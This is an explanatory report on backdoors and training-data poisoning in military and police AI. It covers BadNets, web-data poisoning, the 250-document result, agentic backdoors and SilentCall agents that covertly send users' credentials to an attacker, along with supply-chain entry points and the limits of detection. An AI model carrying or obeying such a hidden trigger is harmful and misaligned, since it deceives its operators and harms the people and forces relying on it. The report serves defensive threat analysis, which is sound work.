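# Backdoors and poisoned training data in military and police AI: could an outsider secretly control a whole force?

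## What a backdoor is and what must be true for one to affect a whole force

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in an AI model. The model behaves normally, including in normal testing, until a particular input or circumstance (the trigger) appears. It then does something chosen beforehand by whoever planted the rule (the payload). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a multi-year programme on trojans, called TrojAI, in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a program that watches a computer network for intruders. An attacker who poisons the program's training data can later evade detection by including the trigger in his traffic.

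Backdoors are a particular concern for armed forces and police because a force that installs one model across its fleet (all its deployed machines or software agents) also installs any hidden rule in that model. A signal that works on one machine might therefore work on all of them. But an outsider must meet six separate conditions to achieve this, and if he misses even one, the attack does nothing or affects only one machine.

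### How a model gets from training data to a fleet

An AI model of the kind at issue is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by training. They collect inputs x₁, x₂, … (images, say) with the right answers z₁, z₂, …, and choose a loss function L that measures how far the model's output F(x) falls from the right answer. An algorithm then searches for the weights θ that make the total loss as small as possible:

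θ* = the θ that minimises L(F_θ(x₁), z₁) + L(F_θ(x₂), z₂) + …

Every example in that sum affects the weights, and planted examples count in the same way as honest ones. If someone adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, all labelled "speed limit", the weights that fit the data best will link the sticker to the label "speed limit". This is called data poisoning, and it is the most studied way to create a backdoor.

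Few buyers train a model from scratch. The first and largest stage, pretraining, usually uses data gathered from the web. For a language model, the "right answer" at this stage is the next piece of text. A contractor or a force then fine-tunes the pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as infrared pictures of military vehicles. Even in 2017, fine-tuning could take a few hours on one graphics processor, while training from scratch took weeks on many. Language models usually also go through safety training, a kind of fine-tuning meant to make them helpful and prevent harmful behaviour.

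The finished weights are a file that an operator can copy onto each drone or camera, or keep on a server that thousands of people query. The model behaves the same either way. The file also changes over time. Target-recognition models need a continuous supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate as an enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. With each update, someone could plant a backdoor or accidentally remove one.

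### The conditional policy

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a conditional policy, a rule with two branches. Let s stand for everything that bears on the model's next step: the current input, the documents and tools around it, its stored memory, and the settings of the software that runs it. Let T(s) equal 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 when it does not. The probability that the system takes action a is then

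p(a | s) = p_malicious(a | s) if T(s) = 1

p(a | s) = p_benign(a | s) if T(s) = 0

The attacker wants the first branch to work reliably, the second to look like an honest model, and T to almost never equal 1 by accident. T can depend on something other than a secret password, and Matsuoka lists dates, places, unusual combinations of ordinary words, the presence of a particular software tool, and circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation.

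The formula also explains why ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors. Suppose a share q of the test inputs contain the trigger, and the model scores A₀ without it and A₁ with it. The tester measures

accuracy = (1 − q) × A₀ + q × A₁

A tester who does not know the trigger will almost always have q = 0, so A₁ does not affect the score. Even if one test image in a thousand contained the trigger, and the model failed on all of those images, the score would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice.

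### The road-sign experiment

The standard first demonstration is *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, then checks it on test images the firm has never seen. The model was trained on 8,612 images to find road signs in pictures from a car and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Playing the dishonest firm, the researchers added copies of training pictures with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note digitally pasted onto the sign, and relabelled the stop signs in those copies as speed limits. They tried three different stickers.

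| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The flower model was more accurate on clean signs than the model without a backdoor. A customer with a target of, say, 85% would have accepted all four models. The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was, because accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the model without a backdoor to 76.3% in the bomb model. A tester who broke the results down by class might have questioned that drop, but would have needed a model without a backdoor for comparison, and a customer who outsources the training usually has none.

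The sticker does not by itself explain the errors. In a second version of the attack, where the payload was any wrong label, the honest model still classified 82.0% of stickered signs correctly, while the tampered one managed 1.3%. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The tampered model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often.

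Gu and colleagues then retrained a tampered model on clean Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% of a model retrained from an untampered one. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other model. Part of the backdoor had survived retraining, but in a much weaker form. It caused more mistakes, which is far short of letting an attacker control the model's output. Strengthening the backdoor cut accuracy with the trigger to 45.1%, but it also cut accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, making the tampering easier to notice.

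All of this assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process. Most outsiders would have far less.

### What a backdoor is not

Several other attacks on AI systems can cause the same damage as a backdoor. If an attack would also work on an honestly trained copy of the same model, it does not depend on a backdoor in the weights.

A jailbreak passes that test because a user gets around the model's safety training just by wording a request a certain way, and nobody has tampered with anything beforehand. So does a deceptive input, which researchers call an adversarial example. Someone studies a model that nobody has tampered with, finds a pattern it misreads, and paints that pattern on a vehicle. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger and make it inconspicuous, whereas one who designs a deceptive input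 has to use a weakness the model already has. Military planners are interested in both. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) describe Chinese troops learning to disguise vehicles from AI sensors and to feed poisoned data to an opponent.

Malicious instructions can also be placed in an email or web page that a language model reads while working. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, because the bad behaviour comes from the instruction itself, which must be supplied each time. Ordinary malware is executable code hidden in the package that contains the weights, or in the software around them. It doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, and conventional security tools scan for it.

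A dormant instruction in an agent's long-term memory or in a plug-in falls between these, because it can wait for a trigger as a backdoor does while the weights remain clean. Matsuoka treats it as a system-level implant and insists on specifying where any implant is, because the repair depends on the location. Replacing the weights removes a backdoor in them but doesn't remove a poisoned memory.

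### Which models forces use, and which can act alone

The US military has quickly adopted language-model assistants. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number of eligible staff at 3 million. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior official as saying that 1.7 million of them had used the portal by late September, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure that another official gave within days. The two counts are inconsistent, but by either one, a handful of models now serves most of the department, and officials plan to extend them to secret and top-secret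 networks.

Most of that use is office work in which a person reads the output. The exceptions are agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as email or databases to carry out a series of steps. Staff had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil by the spring. That total doesn't distinguish agents that only draft memos from agents that can change records, though a backdoor could do much more damage through the latter.

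Decision support is closer to the use of force. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence feeds and speeds up the choice of targets. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and officials credit it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting such tools, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026).

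People decide whether to act on a decision-support system's recommendations. How much protection that gives depends on how long they have to review them. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. The policy institute IAPS warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that errors in these systems can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even where a human formally remains in control. Human review would be a real obstacle to a backdoor that slightly shifted recommendations, but the backdoor could still influence decisions.

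Drones come closest to acting alone. Ukraine's defence ministry describes long-range drones that find their position by comparing the ground with stored satellite images and switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). No person approves the drone's actions during that approach. The CSIS study estimates that such navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, so there is a strong incentive to use it more widely.

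Sources disagree on whether any fielded drone also picks its own target. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a CSIS finding that no AI deployed in Ukraine handles every step from identifying a target to striking it. A more recent entry in the OECD's incident database, *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), describes official tests of drones that detect and strike moving ground targets autonomously. Six of the seven companies' systems passed, and the testers recommended them for purchase. The entry is an AI-written summary, so its wording deserves some caution, but the move toward greater autonomy is clear enough. Part of the dispute is about words. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning,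 so an assessor does better to ask which steps a given machine takes after the last human approval.

American drone programmes are still scattered, which offers some protection against a common fault, but that may not last. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan to bring them under one headquarters by October 2027. This would make common purchasing more likely, though the programmes could still use different models.

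All of this reporting concerns armed forces, and there is less public evidence about police. The most familiar police use is face recognition, in which software compares a face from a camera with a watch list or photograph database and returns likely matches. An officer is supposed to check these matches before acting. Some departments also fly drones or use language models to draft reports. An outsider can seldom establish which version of a vendor's model a particular police force runs, what data went into it, how many other forces share it, and how carefully officers check the matches. The risk depends on these facts, so any estimate of it is less certain for a police force than for an armed force.

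### Six conditions

For a backdoor to give an outsider control over a whole force, all of the following must hold for the same model.

1. The outsider gets in. He needs some way to alter the training data, the weights, or the route by which either reaches the force.
2. The tampering takes. The model has to learn the rule well enough to follow it reliably, without losing so much accuracy that the buyer rejects it.
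3. The rule survives later training. Vendors and forces fine-tune and update what they buy, and the Swedish road signs show that a backdoor can come through such retraining badly weakened.
4. Nobody finds it. Accuracy tests are a low bar, but a serious buyer can also scan the weights, search for triggers and watch the model in use.
5. The trigger reaches many units, at roughly the time the attacker wants. A sticker on a sign reaches one camera at a time. A date reaches every machine with a working clock, and a phrase in a widely shared document can reach every assistant that processes it.
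6. The units that receive the trigger can do something that matters. Matsuoka's example is an organisation in which some agents can only draft text while others hold credentials for its files and backups; the same hidden rule is harmless in the first group and destructive in the second. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot send secrets anywhere, whatever its weights contain.

Matsuoka works through a similar chain for language-model agents. He found no publicly documented case up to 5 August 2026 in which an attacker had completed it, although researchers have demonstrated the separate pieces. He adds that lasting damage also requires recovery to fail, for instance because the same agents can delete the backups.

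Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions gives the right overall figure only if each is the chance of meeting that condition once the attacker has met the earlier ones. Those chances can be much higher than they look in isolation, so multiplying six even chances to get about 1.6% could understate the risk. Someone inside a vendor's training pipeline already has access, can plant the rule with care, knows what later training the model will undergo and may know which tests the customer runs. Someone who can only post text on the web has none of those advantages.

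## Finding where an outsider could tamper with data or weights

Many people and organizations handle an AI model before a force installs it, and an outsider needs access to only one of them to tamper with it. The table follows the supply chain from the web pages used in pretraining to the updates sent to machines in service. "Reach" means the machines that would carry a successful backdoor, though the attacker would still have to get the trigger to them.

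| Entry point | Access an outsider needs | Reach | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Ability to publish or edit pages that developers collect | Every model trained on the collection, in any country | The page, if someone kept a copy |
| Purchased or contractor-labelled data | A job or an accomplice at the supplier | Every model trained on that dataset | Wrong labels, linked to a worker's account |
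| Field data | Influence over what the force's sensors record | Units that share the retrained model | The recordings |
| Downloaded base models and adapters | An account on a public site, and a customer who downloads | Every product built on the file | The file and the account that uploaded it |
| Fine-tuning sets | Write access to a private dataset, or authorship of a public one | Every copy of the fine-tuned model | Changed records, if the owner keeps old versions |
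| Training and hosting infrastructure | Stolen credentials, a software flaw or an insider | Everyone who uses the altered model | Access logs, and weights that differ from a saved copy |
| Update distribution | Control of the channel that releases updates | Every machine that installs the update | The update file on each machine |

Anyone can post material on the web, but it will be only a tiny part of a model's training data, and the person posting it can't foresee the model's final use. Anyone can also upload a model and choose all its weights, but they then have to hope that the right customer downloads it. Someone who controls an update decides exactly which weights every machine will run.

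### Web data

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Whoever trains a model downloads the pictures, perhaps years after the list was made. By then some of the domain names have expired, and a buyer can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, calculated that in 2022 they could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two big collections of captioned images, for $60. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 pictures. Their second attack targeted Wikipedia, which many developers download as periodic snapshots. A false edit made just before a snapshot gets into the training data even if a volunteer removes it minutes later.

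Even a 0.01% share could matter, because the number of planted examples is more important than their share, as the security firm AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* points out. Carlini and colleagues showed that they could have planted the pictures, but not that a model trained on them would have learned a backdoor.

The $60 price dates from 2022. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and proposed that they publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, so that a swapped picture would no longer match. Checking the fingerprints protects against later swaps, but not against a page that was already malicious when the compilers first visited it. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues were still warning that servers can change owners while developers continue to trust them.

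Pravda, a network with links to Russia, has been putting manipulated material where developers are likely to collect training data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes how the network got content into several language editions of Wikipedia. The content is propaganda, and Hershkovitz reports no trigger in it, but it suggests that the network's operators have the patience to plant text on a large scale.

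IAPS's *AI Integrity* makes a stronger claim, that someone has already used web data to backdoor a major model. It reports that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The account is second-hand and includes no measurements, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. Two simpler explanations would need to be ruled out. If R1 had web search switched on, it may have read the planted text during the conversation, which would be prompt injection. If the same wording also works on models that weren't trained on the repositories, it is an ordinary jailbreak. A convincing test would run the downloaded weights offline and compare them with a model trained without the text. Even if IAPS is right, users unlocking their own sessions doesn't show that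 an outsider could steer other people's machines.

Investigators would have little evidence after a real attack of this kind. Banerjee, who also writes for IAPS, notes that poisoned examples can leave no obvious traces in the finished model. The altered web page would be better evidence, but the attacker can change it back once the developers have copied it.

### Purchased, labelled and field data

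A force can seldom find enough labelled infrared pictures of enemy armour on the web, so it buys them or pays people to label its own. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, suggests that an attacker could exploit this route by placing recruited agents in foreign laboratories, academic pipelines, military contractors or data repositories. He considers a compromised AI engineer the hardest and riskiest option, but also the most likely to succeed.

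Crude poisoning of labels is fairly easy to catch. A second person labelling Gu and colleagues' stickered stop signs, for instance, would have disagreed with the planted labels. But double labelling doesn't catch the clean-label attacks that Conti also mentions, in which the labels are right and the pictures themselves have been tampered with.

Field data comes partly from the enemy, who decides what his vehicles look like. Singer and Graham describe Chinese methods that include coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another on radar, infrared and camera. But the enemy does not write the labels. If he paints a mark on his tanks and the force's analysts correctly label them as tanks, the model learns that marked tanks are tanks. To create a trigger this way, he would have to fool the analysts too, or rely on software that labels recordings without human review. Field data therefore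 seems a better way to reduce a model's accuracy than to control the model. Commercial systems have already faced attempts to reduce their accuracy. Reese and colleagues cite efforts to gradually shift what Gmail's spam filter treats as unwanted.

### Downloaded models and adapters

Developers share models on public sites such as Hugging Face. They also share adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a base model behaves. If a contractor builds a product on a download that someone has tampered with, every copy of the product contains whatever tampering survives the contractor's own training.

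Security researchers have found model files on these sites that run malicious code as soon as someone loads them, which shows that criminals see the sites as a way to reach victims. These files are not evidence of how common backdoors are because, as Reese and colleagues note, they did not rely on hidden triggers. The industry responded with scanners and with safetensors, a file format designed to store weights without executable code. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), these measures deal only with what happens at loading and do not examine how the model behaves afterwards.

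Getting the right person to download a tampered file is harder than making one. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers imitated a trusted name to try to trick users into taking a tampered model. Adapters can spread further from their source, because users merge them into other models and upload the result. A buyer who gets a model after several such steps may not know that it contains the adapter. AISLE has demonstrated backdoors of this kind in five open-weight models, triggered by which software project a file belongs to.

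### Attacks on post-training

Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, including fine-tuning and safety training. In *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft in November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues explain how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. An overlapping group measured this kind of attack in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). They played a developer who fine-tunes a good open-weight model, hides a backdoor in it and publishes it under an innocent description. After that, the developer cannot control who uses the model or in what software. The trigger can be in material that the agent reads during a task, such as a file, and the payload is a command that the surrounding software runs, often with all the user's privileges.

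The researchers tampered with two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and tried three payloads, which wiped the user's files, stole data or opened the machine to remote control. When half of the fine-tuning examples carried the backdoor, the attack worked in 84% to 95% of trials on unfamiliar tasks. When a tenth or fewer did, it never worked on such tasks, though the researchers tested only one payload at that level. An attacker who publishes the whole model can choose the share of backdoored examples, which is usually impossible for someone slipping examples into another person's dataset.

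The backdoor also worked, though less reliably, in software the researchers had not designed it for. It succeeded in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger in Claude Code, the coding program they had used for the poisoned examples. The rates were 74% and 77% in another program, Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

Syros and colleagues also tested a payload tied to a tool that only Claude Code offers. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials with the smaller model and 95% with the larger when the tool was present, but never when it was absent, even if the trigger was in plain view. This should worry a force more than the main success rates, because a model could pass every test at the vendor's site and misbehave only inside the force's own system. The attacker would have to know what distinguishes that system, which is easy to learn for a commercial coding program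 and much harder for a classified network.

A buyer might even prefer the tampered version. After extra training to repair the damage, the smaller tampered model scored 35.6% on a test of command-line work, compared with 31.0% for the original. But it scored two points lower than the original on a second test, and the larger tampered model stayed below its original's overall score on both. The laboratory experiment also doesn't show whether any force would build on a model from an unknown publisher.

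A force's own fine-tuning set is harder to reach than a public site because it normally sits on a private system, and it is small enough for people to inspect. But an attacker who does reach it affects hardly anyone but the target force, so the tampering is less likely to be discovered by accident. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites 2024 work by Feng and Tramèr showing that a corrupted base model can also let an attacker steal the data on which a later user fine-tunes it. For a force, that data could include secret imagery.

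### Training and hosting infrastructure

Organisations that rent computers for AI store their weights and data on a provider's machines, alongside those of other customers. Reese and colleagues describe two investigations of such services by the security firm Wiz. At SAP, whose AI platform serves large businesses, weak settings let Wiz's researchers reach customers' private files and move through the shared system. At Hugging Face, poor separation between customers gave them access to private models. Wiz was looking for flaws to report, and there is no sign that anybody used these flaws to alter a model, but an outsider could have got far enough into these live commercial services to attempt it.

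In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins reports similar work by IBM's attack-testing team on training platforms from Amazon and Microsoft. The team used poisoned models to run its own code on the platforms, an attack closer to malware than to a backdoor. Still, an intruder who can replace a stored model with one that runs code could presumably replace it with one that has a hidden trigger.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a method called Lazarus that implants a backdoor by making small changes to a model without retraining it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) puts the change at fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model. An outsider with brief access to the weights file could therefore implant a backdoor. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개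 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, reports that nobody had observed real abuse of the method by mid-November.

Attackers have also broken into the software that connects users to models. Microsoft (2026) analysed an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway, a program that passes an organisation's requests to outside model providers. Such a gateway can hold the keys to those providers' services and the settings that determine which model answers. Microsoft's account concerns access to credentials and does not describe a swapped model. In principle, however, someone who controls the routing could send all of an organisation's requests to their own model without changing the original weights.

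Insiders can tamper with training without having to break in. At ByteDance, which created TikTok, an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. Reese and colleagues take this from a Chinese news report that Reuters cited, and few details are public. If the report is true, even a junior employee could interfere with training at one of the world's largest technology companies. But nobody has alleged a hidden trigger, and sabotage that spoils a training run tends to attract attention, which someone planting a backdoor must avoid. The other insider cases in the TrojAI survey, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, are accusations of theft, though a thief with that kind of access might have been able to change things as well as copy them.

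### Update distribution

Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that in November 2026 attackers got malicious code into two official releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents. Whenever Python, the programming language the package uses, started up, the code stole login credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for services that developers use to build and release software. This was ordinary malware, and Kovacs reports no change to any model's weights. But installing only official releases would not have protected a customer, and credentials of this sort might let a thief into the systems where an organisation trains and stores its models.

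Automatic installation makes the problem worse. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a single malicious entry in a shared library of agent plug-ins can spread to every agent that installs from it automatically. Tampered weights could spread the same way if a force let its machines install new weights without a pause. Update distribution is the entry point best suited to attacking a whole force, because one file reaches every machine after the vendor has finished testing. It is also among the easier ones to investigate afterwards, because each machine holds a copy of the file that investigators can compare with the vendor's original. The comparison won't reveal the tampering if the attacker altered the original.

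### Why the lack of known attacks proves little

None of these incidents involves a hidden trigger in a model that a military or police force was using. Reese and colleagues also report that experiments with TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attack on widely deployed AI systems. They rightly warn that this does not guarantee safety.

The detectors could have missed backdoors. By the programme's own account, weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models, and traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models. The researchers also searched models on a public site, whereas a state that wanted a backdoor in a military system would have more reason to target a contractor's private weights. Investigators usually discover ordinary malware through its effects, but a backdoor that nobody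 has triggered causes no incident to investigate. Even after someone triggers it, a missed target or a bad recommendation may look like a mistake that a model without a backdoor would make. The clean result is still evidence that crude backdoors are not already common in small, popular models.

### Evidence that states are interested

States' interest is easier to document than their actions. Conti argues that the United States should poison the training data of adversaries' military AI, as covert action with a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He calls a backdoor that activates only under specific conditions "the ultimate goal". He also thinks the United States is particularly exposed to such attacks because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. The article expresses his personal view, not US policy, and claims less than its title suggests. Conti expects corrupted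 data to make misidentification more likely and to erode an enemy's confidence in its machines, but he does not promise control over them.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen find no rule of international law that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself. They think that poisoning the data China uses to develop AI would probably not amount to a use of force, but could still be unlawful intervention if the aim was to coerce China. They say they are not advocating such operations. If they are right, the law does little to prevent data poisoning in peacetime, and China could use the same reasoning to defend its own operations.

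Singer and Graham report that a 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists backdoor insertion among the ways to attack an enemy's AI, alongside data pollution and deceptive inputs. Most of the activity they describe is more familiar deception. Chinese firms advertise camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, inflatable radar decoys with moving parts, and equipment that generates false signals. Others, including Tencent, sell software that tests AI models for weaknesses and guards them against tainted data. Singer and Graham think such tools also improve the skills needed to attack someone else's model. They do not report what the Chinese military has bought, and none of the products they describe plants a backdoor.

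Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research arm supported the work behind Hershkovitz's primer, which the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv published in April 2026. Hershkovitz argues that attackers may not have to breach a classified system if they can leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to take it in. Such material could then lie dormant until a crisis. He advises operators of government AI systems to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan for working with unreliable outputs. The four cases behind his warning are less alarming than his advice, and none concerns a military system. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in public in 2016, the web-data attacks of 2023, the Pravda network, and a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

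## Estimating how much poisoned data an attacker needs

An outsider who can get material into a training set still needs to get in enough of it for the model to learn the hidden rule. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments in which, for some simple payloads, the poisoned share of the training data hardly mattered. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a share, often 0.1%, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they train on the most data. At that share, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) unnoticed in a training set of 260 billion.

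### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. This made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, and they ran each combination three times.

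Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The model was supposed to write normally until it met the trigger and produce gibberish afterwards. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, which meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

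The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the arithmetic is short:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the 600M model's data

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the 13B model's data

If the 13B model had needed the same share of poisoned data as the 600M model, the attacker would have had to plant 0.0035% of 260 billion tokens. That is 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents, roughly 22 times the 250 that were enough. The smallest model was even a little harder to poison than the larger three. Charts in Anthropic's summary show that 250 documents raised its perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the larger three.

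A likely reason is that the trigger phrase occurs only in the poisoned documents, so adding more clean text does not contradict what the model learns from them. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

The result also held for a backdoor that did not produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained 6.9B-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Each example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the rule.

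### Fine-tuning, and what later training did

In fine-tuning the numbers were smaller still. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the same switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For that experiment they fitted a formula, where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples:

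success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Solving for a success rate of 80% gives b ≈ 30 when n is 1,000 and b ≈ 34 when n is 100,000, so an attacker needs only about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other equations would fit their results about as well. The formula is therefore good evidence that dataset size matters little, but the exact figure of 30 is unreliable.

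Training settings mattered much more than dataset size. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. At the lowest rate the researchers tried on GPT-3.5-turbo, an attacker needed 90 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 instead of 20. The developer picks the learning rate, and an outsider usually can't see it.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia they weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In Llama the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero when all the poisoned examples came first and up to 100,000 clean ones followed.

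The researchers also simulated safety training by showing the German-switching models German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. The test favored the defender because the examples directly opposed the payload. A force that doesn't know the payload can't write such targeted examples. The earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiments had also produced backdoors that survived safety training.

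### A payload worth having

Making a military assistant produce gibberish would be a nuisance, but it would not give an attacker control of it. Matsuoka argues that the 250-document result does not prove that the same number of documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that earlier work found more harmful behaviours harder to plant.

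A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a payload that an attacker would actually want. The trigger was meant to make an agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script. The researchers trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on poisoned web text, then gave them clean fine-tuning, safety training and practice on computer tasks. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though the researchers counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts.

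Document counts exaggerate the gap between the two studies, because Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. Their 2,500 documents total about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Yet Hu and colleagues' break-in succeeded only occasionally, partly because its payload was harder to implant and partly because they measured after all the later training, while Souly and colleagues measured before any.

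A dependable backdoor required poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents. At that level, when the trigger was a folder name containing a particular company's name, the 4B model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate for single attempts was 50.9%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rates were only 10.5% and 1.8%. The 32-attempt rate may matter most to an attacker who can keep trying, but one who wants many machines to obey a single signal needs a high single-attempt rate.

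It's unclear whether a fixed count is also enough for this payload. With the rare string as trigger, the same 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6% in the 0.6B model, 20.8% in the 1.7B model and 0.8% in the 4B model. Each figure comes from one training run, and results can vary widely by chance. When the researchers repeated one 1.7B experiment three times at the 0.1% share, the success rates ranged from 24% to 84%.

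### SilentCall

Better evidence on payloads useful to an attacker comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents did the requested job but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning it in their replies. The finished backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

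The researchers fine-tuned a 4B model 161 times to find out how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. Each run used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but it was common from about 1,000. The researchers found no steady trend in installation as the poisoned share of the data increased.

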